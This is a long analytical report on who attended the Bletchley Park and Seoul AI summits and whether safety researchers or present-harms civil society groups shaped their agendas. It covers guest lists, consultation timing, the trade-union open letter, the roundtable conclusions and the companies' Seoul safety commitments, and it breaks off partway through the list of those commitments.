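# Who attended the global AI summits, and whether safety researchers and civil society shaped their agendas

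## How the summits work, and how to tell presence from influence

The global AI summits are international meetings at which governments, technology companies, researchers and civil society organisations discuss the risks, benefits and governance of artificial intelligence. Civil society here means non-governmental, non-commercial bodies such as charities, trade unions, campaign groups and think tanks. The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted since, and Switzerland is to host the next in Geneva. The summits are not based on a treaty and have no permanent secretariat. They usually produce a non-binding declaration that governments endorse, sometimes accompanied by voluntary promises from companies.

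| Host | Date | Official name | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 150 people |
| South Korea, with the United Kingdom (Seoul and online) | 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 20 governments and 30 organisations listed |
| France, with India as co-chair (Paris) | 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Over 1,000 people from more than 100 countries |
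| India (New Delhi) | 16–21 February 2026 | India AI Impact Summit | 600,000 attendees; delegations from more than 100 countries |

The attendance figures for the summits measure different things. The Bletchley figure comes from the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) and is about 50% higher than the roughly 100 that ministers had announced. The Seoul figure is based on the participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which lists organisations but gives no headcount. The Paris figure comes from *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The New Delhi figure comes from NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a blog post on an Indian government website, and counts all 600,000 people who came over six days, most of whom probably had no contact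 with ministers.

### Who decides what, and when

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo written before the Paris summit, describes a system in which the host country draws up the guest list and sets the agenda, and in which each summit's focus has largely followed the host's national priorities. The memo's account of procedure deserves weight because organisers of the earlier summits took part in a workshop that informed it. Its judgement that the first two summits succeeded deserves less weight, because several of the co-authors work for organisations that attended, including Google DeepMind and the Future of Life Institute.

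The British hosts used this control to narrow the subject. The introduction to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) confined the meeting mainly to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and to two dangers from it. These were misuse, such as planning a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, where advanced systems stop acting in line with human intentions. The government left misinformation, bias, discrimination and mass automation to other international bodies and to national policy. It also kept the event small. Matt Clifford, one of the lead organisers, said this was because of the size of the venue and the wish for a focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023).

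South Korea widened the theme six months later. Its deputy director of national security, Wang Yun-jong, told reporters that the agenda would include "innovation and inclusivity" as well as safety (Michigan Public, 2024). France went further and tied the invitations to the theme, so its guests could be expected to agree with its programme. In a background text that IEU Monitoring (2025) republished, the French presidency said it had invited its private-sector and civil society guests "in recognition of their commitment to the action promoted by the Summit".

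Governments negotiate the declaration separately. Each leader has a "sherpa", a personal representative who prepares the summit, and officials at that level bargain over commitments. The timetables suggest that they do most of this before the guests arrive. Governments published the Bletchley Declaration on the opening day, the same day that researchers and campaigners joined the roundtables. Leaders agreed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024, and the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) programme put academia and civil society in the ministers' session on 22 May. That day also produced a second text, the Ministerial Statement, but the leaders' text was already final.

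The summits have had both open and restricted sessions from the start. At Bletchley, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme scheduled mixed roundtables for the first day. They covered misuse, sudden jumps in capability, loss of control and AI's effects on society, and then what developers, governments and scientists should do about them. On the second day the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, convened a much smaller group. The National (2023) reported two leaders' sessions, one for senior figures from governments and international bodies and another that also included the leading AI companies. The government's summary mentions civil society representatives on that day too, without naming them. In this restricted part of the summit, governments and companies agreed a plan for testing new models before release.

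The South Korean presidential office listed the invitees to the Seoul leaders' session, held by video link, as the heads of the G7 countries, Australia and Singapore, plus the UN, the EU, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Samsung. The list included no university, charity or trade union. The Paris summit also kept the leaders' meeting separate, by giving it its own day. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) describes a large forum open to all on 10 February and a meeting of heads of state and government on 11 February.

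Outsiders have the best chance of shaping a summit before the host has fixed its theme, but hardly any of that stage is public. Consultation comes next, and its value depends on when it happens. The UK government promised that four official pre-summit events would "feed directly into the summit planning". But it had published the summit's five objectives on 4 September 2023, and the events ran from 11 to 25 October. It released the programme on 16 October, before two of the four had taken place. Scientists who spoke at the Royal Society on 25 October could still inform a minister's briefing, but it was too late to change what the summit was about. Ministers and officials had also begun talking to selected groups in September, at about the same time as the objectives were published or later. France started earlier in its own cycle, with working groups that met from the summer of 2024 and whose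 task was to help build the summit's outcomes.

While a declaration is being drafted, outsiders need a government to propose their wording in the negotiation. In the open sessions, guests can still get an idea into the chair's summary, and perhaps through it onto the next host's agenda. Once a text is final, campaigners can press governments to honour it or not to sign it. In Paris, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on severe risks from AI, called on countries not to sign.

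### Two groups that wanted different things

On AI, "civil society" includes at least two constituencies that have often wanted opposite things from a summit agenda, though officials tend to speak of it as one.

Safety-focused researchers and advocates are people and organisations whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI, such as humans losing control of it or attackers using it to cause mass casualties. Present-harms groups are organisations concerned mainly with harm AI already causes through discrimination, surveillance, poor labour conditions and the concentration of power in a few companies. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces this division in British policy to the 2010s, before the summits began, when the young AI safety movement worried about future systems while legislators concentrated on bias and unfair outcomes from existing systems.

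The Bletchley guest list included both safety researchers and groups focused on present harms, but the agenda favoured the researchers. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) attendee list has the Centre for AI Safety and the Alignment Research Center, which work on severe risks, and the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, which are known for work on biased systems and corporate power. It includes no trade unions. The summit was about the safety researchers' own subject, while the government had assigned most of the present-harms groups' subject to other forums. More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners signed an open letter to Sunak on behalf of the "communities and workers most affected by AI", the local news site NEN reported. Unions and civil society groups widely called the event a "missed opportunity", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit*,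 partly because it put speculative future risks ahead of harms already under way.

The concerns of safety-focused researchers took up less of the official agenda in Paris than at Bletchley, even though the French government invited far more people. It made the future of work and public-interest AI official themes. A number of safety-focused researchers were in the city, but CSIS found them mostly at side events, where loss of human control was actively discussed, while the leaders talked about investment and adoption.

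Some organisations belong to both groups. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that attended Bletchley and Seoul, studies how existing systems treat people and also argues for oversight of the most capable models. Others fit neither, including several that the British government listed under "academia and civil society", such as the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a state research funder, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an organ of the African Union. Safety researchers employed by AI companies attend, if at all, in their employer's delegation. Counting the names listed under each category is therefore a poor way to measure either group's presence.

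### A ladder from invitation to implementation

Velasco and colleagues rank countries by "level of involvement", from attending and observing, through contributing to discussion, to negotiating and endorsing the final agreement. Outsiders cannot endorse a declaration, so the scale needs different upper levels for them. Five levels are enough to sort most claims about influence.

1. Being invited. An official list or the organisation's own announcement is sufficient evidence. It establishes that the host saw some use in having the organisation there, which may have been expertise and may have been the look of the thing.
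2. Speaking in a session. This takes a programme with names, a recording, or an account from someone in the room. A roundtable seat falls short, since a participant may have said nothing.
3. Advising or drafting beforehand. The evidence is a dated document, such as a submission, a commission from the government or the membership list of a working group, and the date has to fall before the decision in question.
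4. Seeing a demand appear in an official text. Here one needs the demand in writing from before the summit and the final text to set beside it. General words like "safe" or "inclusive" match almost anybody's demands and count for little.
5. Seeing the demand carried out. The proof has to come from outside the declaration: a budget, a working institution, a law, a published safety policy that a company then follows.

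A group can see its idea adopted without attending a summit. In 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed that Britain convene a global summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. Ritchie and colleagues treat Bletchley as the fulfilment of that proposal, four years late. But Bletchley was about a subject the committee had thought overblown. The committee worried mainly about algorithmic bias, data protection and the market power of big technology companies, and it had dismissed superintelligence as out of keeping with reality.

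That case is a reason for particular caution about the fourth rung, where advocates most often claim success. A campaigner's demand can turn up in a declaration for at least two reasons other than the campaigner's influence. The host may have wanted the same thing from the beginning and invited people who agreed, so that one government shaped both the guest list and the text. Or several parties may have asked for it at once. British parliamentarians were concerned about discrimination from 2016, so a sentence about bias in a later text could come from a present-harms group, a minister or a civil servant copying an earlier policy paper.

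Better evidence of influence would be a change between two drafts after an identifiable intervention, a negotiator's testimony, or wording so specific that only one source is plausible. Text that contradicts the host's known preferences is also stronger evidence than text that repeats them. The clearest case is an official mandate. By the second day of Bletchley, the British government had commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair the writing group of an international report on the science of frontier AI, so researchers' role in writing it doesn't have to be inferred from its contents.

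### Gaps in the record

Most of the evidence that would settle such questions is missing. The British government published the names of the organisations at Bletchley and Seoul but not of the individual attendees, and no list gives speaking time. In January 2024 Andrew Western, a Labour MP, asked for the names of Bletchley's attendees. In a reply reproduced in StreetGuide's *AI Safety Summit* (2024), the minister promised a more detailed list "in due course" and cited data protection rules.

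Even the lists of governments differ. The Bletchley list, which dates from the eve of the summit, includes New Zealand but not Chile, while Velasco and colleagues' list of participants that signed the declaration includes Chile but not New Zealand. The Seoul list contains 20 governments, but 27 countries and the EU signed the Ministerial Statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, was counted as academia or civil society at Bletchley but was listed among the companies in Seoul.

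Records of what people said are less detailed. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) roundtable summaries for the second day name the ministers who chaired, but attribute no statements to anyone else by name. The government cautioned that the statements in its summary of the pre-summit events represented neither its own policy nor a consensus. The chair's summary of Bletchley includes a proposal that governments might in some circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer has proved it safe. The proposal is introduced only with "it was suggested", so it could have come from a safety researcher, a minister or the head of an AI company.

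The negotiations over declarations are entirely private. Unless a draft leaks or an official talks, the public sees only who came and what governments signed. People have to infer what happened in between from dates, earlier demands and the recollections of those with an interest in how the events are described.

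## Bletchley Park 2023: who was invited and who set the agenda

The British government published its list of confirmed attendees on 31 October 2023, the day before the summit opened. The list has 46 entries for academia and civil society, 40 for industry, 27 for governments and 7 for multilateral bodies such as UNESCO and the OECD. That makes 120 organisations, or 121 with Britain, which did not list itself.

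The total number of organisations exceeds the "around 100 attendees" that Matt Clifford had announced, even if each sent only one person. It is consistent with the government's later count of about 150 people, which left about 30 places for second delegates and the hosts. Part of the growth probably came from industry. UKTN had reported that Clifford intended to admit only companies building the most powerful models, so that their systems would come under proper scrutiny. The final list also included Sony, Salesforce, the cybersecurity company Darktrace and the defence contractors Palantir and Helsing, which few people would have counted among those companies.

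The list also counts the University of Oxford three times, once under its own name and once each for the Oxford Internet Institute and the Blavatnik School of Government. Three African governments (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and one Latin American government (Brazil) confirmed attendance, and only 6 of the 46 academic and civil society entries are based outside Europe and North America. China's inclusion was contentious. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, a commentary for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, judged that Sunak appeared to have withstood the controversy.

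The government did not group its guests by their concerns about AI, so the table below divides the 46 academic and civil society entries by each organisation's main public work at the time. Assigning organisations to these categories takes some judgement.

| Kind of organisation | Entries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | Alignment Research Center, Centre for AI Safety, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Centre for the Governance of AI, Concordia AI, Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy | 7 |
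| Present harms | Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, Centre for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla Foundation | 5 |
| Universities and their institutes | Among them Berkeley, Columbia, Montréal, Oxford and Stanford | 18 |
| Academies, other research institutes and public research funders | Among them the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the Chinese Academy of Sciences | 8 |
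| General policy think tanks | Brookings Institution, Carnegie Endowment, RAND Corporation | 3 |
| Hard to place | African Commission on Human and People's Rights, Cohere for AI, Collective Intelligence Project, Partnership on AI, Real ML | 5 |

Two more safety-focused organisations, Apollo Research and Conjecture, appear among the 40 industry entries, bringing the total to nine. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Conjecture, a London start-up, works on keeping advanced AI under human control. Anthropic's founders also give safety as their reason for starting the company, but it belongs with the developers because it builds and sells frontier models. No industry entry is a clear present-harms group, though the Omidyar Group, a philanthropic investor, is the closest.

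The apparent lean towards safety-focused groups, nine against five, depends on how a few organisations are classified. Counting the African Commission, the Collective Intelligence Project, the Partnership on AI and Real ML as present-harms groups would give each side nine. Leaving out the Ada Lovelace Institute, because it works on both kinds of risk, would make the count nine to four. The 18 university entries could change the balance either way, since the list doesn't name individuals. The Université de Montréal, for example, employs both Yoshua Bengio, who had warned publicly about extinction, and people who study discrimination by algorithms.

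The attendee list included no trade unions, consumer organisations or large human rights organisations that campaign on surveillance, such as Amnesty International, Liberty and Privacy International. The law firm Allen & Overy, in *The UK’s AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*, noted that no regulators attended either, although British regulators spoke at an event on the AI Fringe, a programme of public discussions outside the summit. The groups at Bletchley that focused on present harms were mostly research and advocacy bodies specialising in technology, and none answered to a membership of workers or consumers.

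### How severe risk became the subject

Britain's focus on catastrophic risk was recent. The government's March 2023 white paper on AI regulation gave only a few words to existential risk, meaning a risk to humanity's survival. In May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats", according to the official account reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*. At the end of that month hundreds of scientists and technology executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. When Sunak announced the summit in June, policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023).

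That sequence makes it hard to separate the influence of safety researchers from that of companies. The Centre for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised the extinction statement, but the heads of all three companies that met Sunak in May also signed it. Sunak heard the same warning from campaigners, Turing Award winners and the chief executives of the companies building the systems.

The UK government had settled the summit's theme by 4 September, when it set out five objectives. Four concerned the risks or safety of frontier AI, and the fifth was to show how safe AI could do good. The government gave one concrete example of a danger, the spread of information that could undermine biosecurity. It published a fuller scope document on 25 September, more than five weeks before the guest list.

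The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* defined AI safety broadly, to include deliberate or accidental harm, whether physical, psychological or economic, to anyone from a single person to the whole world. This would include wrongful dismissal by an algorithm. The document limited the summit to misuse and loss of control on the grounds that these dangers were new and urgent, while the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7 and others were already working on the rest. The hosts therefore excluded the present-harms groups' concerns by leaving them to other international bodies, not by defining "safety" narrowly.

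The scope document names no author, but it identifies Clifford and Jonathan Black as the prime minister's representatives for the summit. Neither came from safety research. Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people found start-ups, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which later appeared on the guest list. Black was a former senior diplomat.

The closest ties to safety researchers were through the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that Sunak funded with £100 million to evaluate advanced models. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an investor who had called for a slowdown in the race towards "God-like AI" in an April 2023 *Financial Times* essay. Its advisory board included Bengio and Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center. The taskforce had a place in the opening plenary alongside the leading AI nations, and UK Parliament's *Update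 on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement, credits the taskforce's demonstrations with informing attendees about the urgency of the risks. People who shared the safety researchers' outlook therefore held official positions and could supply evidence to the summit as part of the host's team. This does not prove that they chose the theme, but it gave them far more access than a seat at a roundtable would have.

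In *After the Summit*, a University of Southampton position paper, Hawes and Hall (2023) thought it reasonable to suspect that large technology companies had strongly influenced the focus on long-term risk. They pointed out that some of those companies have played down the known risks of their products and tried to prevent regulation of them. Some circumstantial evidence supports the suspicion. According to the government's September announcement, Black and Clifford were opening talks with other countries and "some frontier AI organisations" in the same week that the government published the objectives. Sunak's position on regulation also suited developers. In a speech on 26 October, he said Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

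The theme does not seem to have been chosen purely for the companies' comfort, though. The scope document centred the discussion on their most advanced products, and Clifford wanted developers there to face questions. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported that by October the prime minister was also pressing other governments to accept at the summit that AI could do "catastrophic harm". Whoever first persuaded Sunak had done so before officials drew up the guest list, so the nine safety-focused organisations at Bletchley were more likely invited because of the agenda than responsible for it.

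### What consultation could still change

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, held a roundtable with what the government called a cross-section of civil society groups in the week before it announced the summit's objectives on 4 September. The government did not name the groups or publish what they said. Almost all the other consultation took place after the announcement. In its summary, the government counted 24 events, including roundtables with venture capital firms and with think tanks, and said ministers had attended most of them. Members of the public could put questions to Clifford on X on 2 October and to Donelan on LinkedIn on 16 October.

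Participants raised many issues that the scope document had set aside, including deepfakes, discrimination, jobs, autonomous weapons and monopoly power. Officials recorded that people at the sessions "broadly agreed" with the summit's choice of risks. That claim is in tension with the government's caution that its summary did not represent a consensus. The British Academy's *Joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* page describes the Academy's event, one of the four official ones, as a private roundtable.

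One change to the agenda falls within the consultation period. The programme of 16 October included a roundtable on the integration of frontier AI into society, covering election disruption, bias, online safety and global inequality, although under the scope document much of this was left to other forums. Either someone persuaded officials to restore some of the excluded subjects, or officials decided themselves that a summit without them would be hard to defend. The change may have come from the civil society roundtable, the Turing Institute and British Academy events of 11 and 12 October, or other governments, but no published record connects it to any of them. When the government published the results on 1 November, the session's description no longer included the word "bias", perhaps only because of editing.

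The government also said that its new AI Safety Institute would examine social harms such as bias and disinformation as well as cyber and biological dangers, and presented this as a response to issues that participants had raised. The institute had not yet done any work when the government made this promise, and the promise did not change the summit's own agenda.

### The open letter to Rishi Sunak

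The open letter to Sunak appeared on Monday 30 October, two days before the summit. Three British groups coordinated it: the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 48 unions with 5.5 million members; Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; and the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation. In the full text, which the TUC published, the signatories said that the summit had marginalised the people AI affects most and that the involvement of civil society had been "selective and limited". They also called the summit overly focused on speculation about remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules".

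The signatories gave everyday examples: an algorithm dismissing a worker, a lender profiling an applicant by postcode, police using discredited software to predict crime, and small businesses and artists losing out as a few technology companies gain power. They did not dismiss future dangers altogether, arguing that dealing with these problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". On this view, a government that cannot hold a company accountable for a biased hiring tool is unlikely to control something more powerful.

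The signatories represented far more people than the guests did. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* listed the AFL-CIO, an American federation with 12.5 million workers; the European Trade Union Confederation, with 45 million members; and the International Trade Union Confederation, with 191 million. These memberships overlap, so they cannot be added together. British unions including Unite, Unison and the National Union of Journalists also signed, as did the human rights groups Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and Access Now. Some signatories came from the British AI establishment. Tabitha Goldstaub had chaired the government's AI Council, and Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, had been interim chair of a government advisory board on data ethics that ministers quietly disbanded in September 2023.

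Two of the signatories named in Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, the Connected by Data announcement, are also on the government's guest list: the AI Now Institute and Mozilla (listed as the Mozilla Foundation). Being invited evidently did not resolve their objections. AI Now's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* later made a similar argument, that existential concerns "took center stage" in 2023 and often drew attention away from enforcing existing law against companies.

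The list, which the government published only the day after the letter, supports some of the campaigners' complaints about exclusion better than others. "Selective and limited" is fair, since only five of the 120 organisations, about 4%, were present-harms groups. The campaigners' accompanying statements went further. Kate Bell of the TUC said organisers had denied "unions and wider civil society" proper representation, which is accurate for unions but more debatable for civil society. In Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, Abby Burke complained that the government had excluded people who experience harms along with "other critical expert and activist voices". But the Algorithmic Justice League and AI Now, two of the best-known critical voices, both had places. The complaint about people who experience harms is stronger, because experts on biased software have not necessarily lost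 jobs to it themselves.

The attendance figures also only partly support the accusation that large companies dominated. Industry had 40 entries, a third of the total and fewer than academia and civil society, and several of those were small firms or non-profits. Burke's stronger point was that companies that profit from AI were setting the agenda, and the guest list doesn't show who set it.

The best reply to criticism of the summit's subject came from Hawes and Hall, who were outside government. They accepted that people could reasonably want existing harms at the centre of the summit, and found the criticism about missing rights organisations even harder to dispute. But they noted that no other forum appeared ready to start international work on long-term risk, and saw no obvious sign that starting it had held back cooperation on more immediate problems. The dispute depends on whether political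 attention is scarce. If ministers can give AI only so much time, spending two days on loss of control takes that time away from discrimination. Amnesty International's *UK artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) took that view, warning that commitments made at the summit must not focus on "alarmist narratives". If a summit brings new attention to AI as a whole, the loss is smaller or may not exist.

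The government does not seem to have answered the letter directly. Sunak had defended the focus four days before the letter, saying that people did not need to lose sleep over existential risk right now but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it materialised. On 31 October the government described its consultation as "ambitious and truly inclusive", and on 9 November Paul Scully, the minister for tech and the digital economy, told Parliament that ministers and officials had led an "inclusive public dialogue". Neither document mentions the letter or trade unions. Scully also said the events had let a range of voices be heard "in shaping the key policy decisions", which is hard to reconcile with the government having published its scope document before most of the events took place.

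### The first day at Bletchley

The eight roundtables met behind closed doors on 1 November. Their chairs then reported back by livestream, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one*. The UK government published a page of conclusions, discussed with the chair, for each roundtable that same day.

| Roundtable | Chair | One of the published conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian minister | The latest models make attacks slightly easier for less skilled attackers |
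| Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Nobody can withdraw a dangerous model after its open release |
| Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean minister | A pause in some frontier development may be suitable |
| Integration into society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford Cyber Policy Institute | Known frontier AI endangers democracy and human rights |
| What developers should do | Michelle Donelan, British minister | Company safety policies must improve within months and do not replace regulation |
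| What national policymakers should do | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI | Regulation can drive innovation |
| What the international community should do | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment | Countries should coordinate safety research and model testing |
| What scientists should do | Angela McLean, British government chief scientific adviser | The burden of proving safety should stay with AI vendors |

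Four chairs were government ministers or officials and four came from research institutes and non-profits. None came from the nine safety-focused organisations or the five present-harms groups. Their affiliations mattered because each chair had a say in what the public learned about a closed discussion. The safety researchers' concerns still had a sympathetic hearing, since one of the chairs, Yi Zeng, had signed the extinction statement.

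The summary of the loss-of-control session came closest to a demand from the safety-focused side. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Eight months later, the official British summary included the idea that governments might restrict frontier development more tightly or "potentially even" pause some aspects of it. According to the summary, people can control current systems relatively easily and those systems pose no existential risk, but the evidence is too thin to rule out such a risk from future ones. The institute had a place at the summit, but that and the mention of a pause are weak evidence of its influence. The summary does not attribute the suggestion to anyone, newspapers had covered the idea since spring, and the government published the conclusions as a record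 of discussion with no commitment to act on them.

Schaake's session produced the sharpest statement about present harms. Its conclusions describe the societal risks of known frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality", applying safety researchers' strongest word, "existential", to the present. The session also called on governments to clarify how existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property apply to AI, and to involve a wide cross-section of citizens, including young people. Scientists in McLean's session warned about a concentration of power like the one that followed the growth of the internet. Only one of the eight roundtables was devoted to present harms, but they came up in others too.

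Some governments shared the letter-writers' complaint about who was invited. The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, told Computer Weekly that she would applaud having more people in the discussions to represent themselves, and wanted more voices from the Global South.

### Kamala Harris's speech in London

US Vice President Kamala Harris made the most prominent case for widening the agenda, in a speech at the US embassy in London, about 50 miles from Bletchley. She spoke at 1.43 p.m. on 1 November, during the summit's first day (White House, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). A White House official had told reporters that she would define AI safety and urge other countries to address the "full spectrum of risk", from potential catastrophes to the bias, discrimination and misinformation that were already doing damage (American Presidency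 Project, 2023).

Harris did not deny the dangers on Sunak's agenda, but she argued that concern had to go beyond cyberattacks and bioweapons, according to The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’ of AI risks*. Like Schaake's roundtable, she gave the word "existential" a second meaning, asking whether it is not existential for an elderly man when a faulty algorithm strips him of his health cover. She criticised the industry more harshly than the British hosts did, saying that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing and the stability of democracy. Bloomberg's *Kamala Harris Will Lay Out AI Strategy in London Speech* (2023) reported that she also used the occasion to announce an American AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department.

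The harms listed in the speech closely matched those in the open letter, but domestic policy is a better explanation for this than the campaigners' influence. Two days earlier President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that covered civil rights, consumers and workers as well as safety, and Harris was presenting the same programme abroad. An order of that breadth takes months to prepare, whereas the letter was two days old. American civil rights groups may well have influenced the order while officials were writing it, but they would have done so through national politics, regardless of whom the British invited to the summit.

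### Who stayed for the second day

Harris went on to Bletchley for the second day. The programme's introduction mentioned civil society groups, but it described Sunak's smaller meeting as one of "governments, companies and experts". The government published a list of participants only for the session on safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) statement lists leaders representing ten countries and the European Union: Britain, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United States. It also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. It does not name China, India, Brazil, the three African governments, or any university, charity or research institute.

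This group reached the most practical agreement of the summit. Governments would build the capacity to test new models before and after release, with attention to national security, public safety and significant harm to society, and would plan to share results with one another where they could do so securely. Companies would support independent testing of their next models. Safety researchers had argued for such outside evaluation, and the Alignment Research Center was already doing some of it, but heads of government and the executives whose products were to be tested settled the terms.

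The chair's summary of that day mentions civil society representatives without naming them. They either attended a different session or were in this one but not listed as participants. Other ministers met in parallel roundtables chaired by Donelan, the deputy prime minister Oliver Dowden and the foreign secretary James Cleverly. According to the UK government summaries, the discussion there moved towards public services, skills and economic opportunity. The most pressing danger described in those summaries is disinformation in the following year's elections, which was left to other forums in the September scope document.

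## Seoul 2024: a shorter guest list and the companies' safety commitments

The UK government's participants list for the second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, includes 9 academic and civil society bodies, down from 46 at Bletchley six months earlier. Companies also lost places, but not as many.

| Category | Bletchley | Seoul | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments, including the hosts | 28 | 20 | −29% |
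| Multilateral organisations | 7 | 3 | −57% |
| Academia and civil society | 46 | 9 | −80% |
| Companies and industry bodies | 40 | 18 | −55% |

Of the seven safety-focused non-profits and funders at Bletchley, only the Future of Life Institute and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, were on the Seoul list. Apollo Research and Conjecture, the two safety-focused organisations that Britain had counted as industry, were also missing. Of the five groups focused on present harms, only the Ada Lovelace Institute returned. Humane Intelligence, a newcomer that organises public testing of AI models for bias and other faults, could count as a second such group. The other five entries were the Carnegie Endowment, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Yoshua Bengio's institute Mila and two Korean universities, and there were again no trade unions.

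The hosts do not seem to have favoured either safety-focused organisations or present-harms groups. Safety-focused organisations had 7 of 46 places at Bletchley and 2 of 9 in Seoul, while present-harms groups had 5 at Bletchley and 1 or 2 in Seoul. With numbers this small, a single extra guest would change the comparison. Both groups lost places mainly because Seoul had fewer for outsiders of any kind.

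### A "mini summit", partly online

CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024) calls the event a "mini summit" and treats the lower attendance as a natural result. The leaders met by video, and only the ministers' day was in person. This format explains why the whole list is shorter, but not why attendance from academia and civil society fell by 80% while attendance from governments fell by 29%.

Distance may explain some of the difference. Several of the missing safety organisations are British, and flying to Seoul for a single day of meetings is expensive for a small charity. The Korean foreign ministry also held a separate AI Global Forum at the same site on the second day, so some groups may have gone to that without appearing on the summit's list. CSIS reports that the summit followed the same invitation list as Bletchley. If that list included non-governmental guests, most of the missing groups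 must have declined. But CSIS may mean only governments, and the participants list doesn't show who declined.

The leaders' session on 21 May brought together the same ten countries and the European Union that had attended Bletchley's restricted session on model testing. The South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, and Rishi Sunak chaired it. According to the UK government programme, the chairs would ask a limited number of participants to report on how they were keeping their Bletchley promises, so companies described their own safety measures to heads of government. CSIS mentions only governments and a select group of industry representatives at the session, and no independent researchers.

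Ministers met in Seoul the next day, with guests from industry, academia and civil society. China joined this session but not the leaders' session. The first half dealt with AI safety and the second with "sustainability and resilience", which covered energy use, effects on jobs, misinformation and bias. Present harms had been the main subject of one of the eight roundtables at Bletchley, so they got more time in Seoul, although the groups that work on them had fewer seats. The leaders had just promised in the Seoul Declaration to "actively" include a wide range of stakeholders in discussions of AI, Computer Weekly reported.

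### What the companies promised

On the first day, before the ministers' session, which included outside guests, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Inflection and Zhipu signed although they are not on the participants list. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Tencent attended but did not sign.

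The text is short. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a database of AI governance documents, sets out eight numbered undertakings. Each company promised to publish a "safety framework focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit of February 2025. In substance, the company had to do the following:

1. Assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
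2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and monitor how close its models are to them.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep risks below those thresholds, including security for the weights of unreleased models (the numerical parameters that anyone who stole a model would need to run it).
4. Say what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. "In the extreme", it must not develop or deploy the model at all if no safeguards can bring the risk back down.
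5. Keep improving its ability to do all this, and assign staff and money to it.
6. Tell the public how it is carrying out the promises, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

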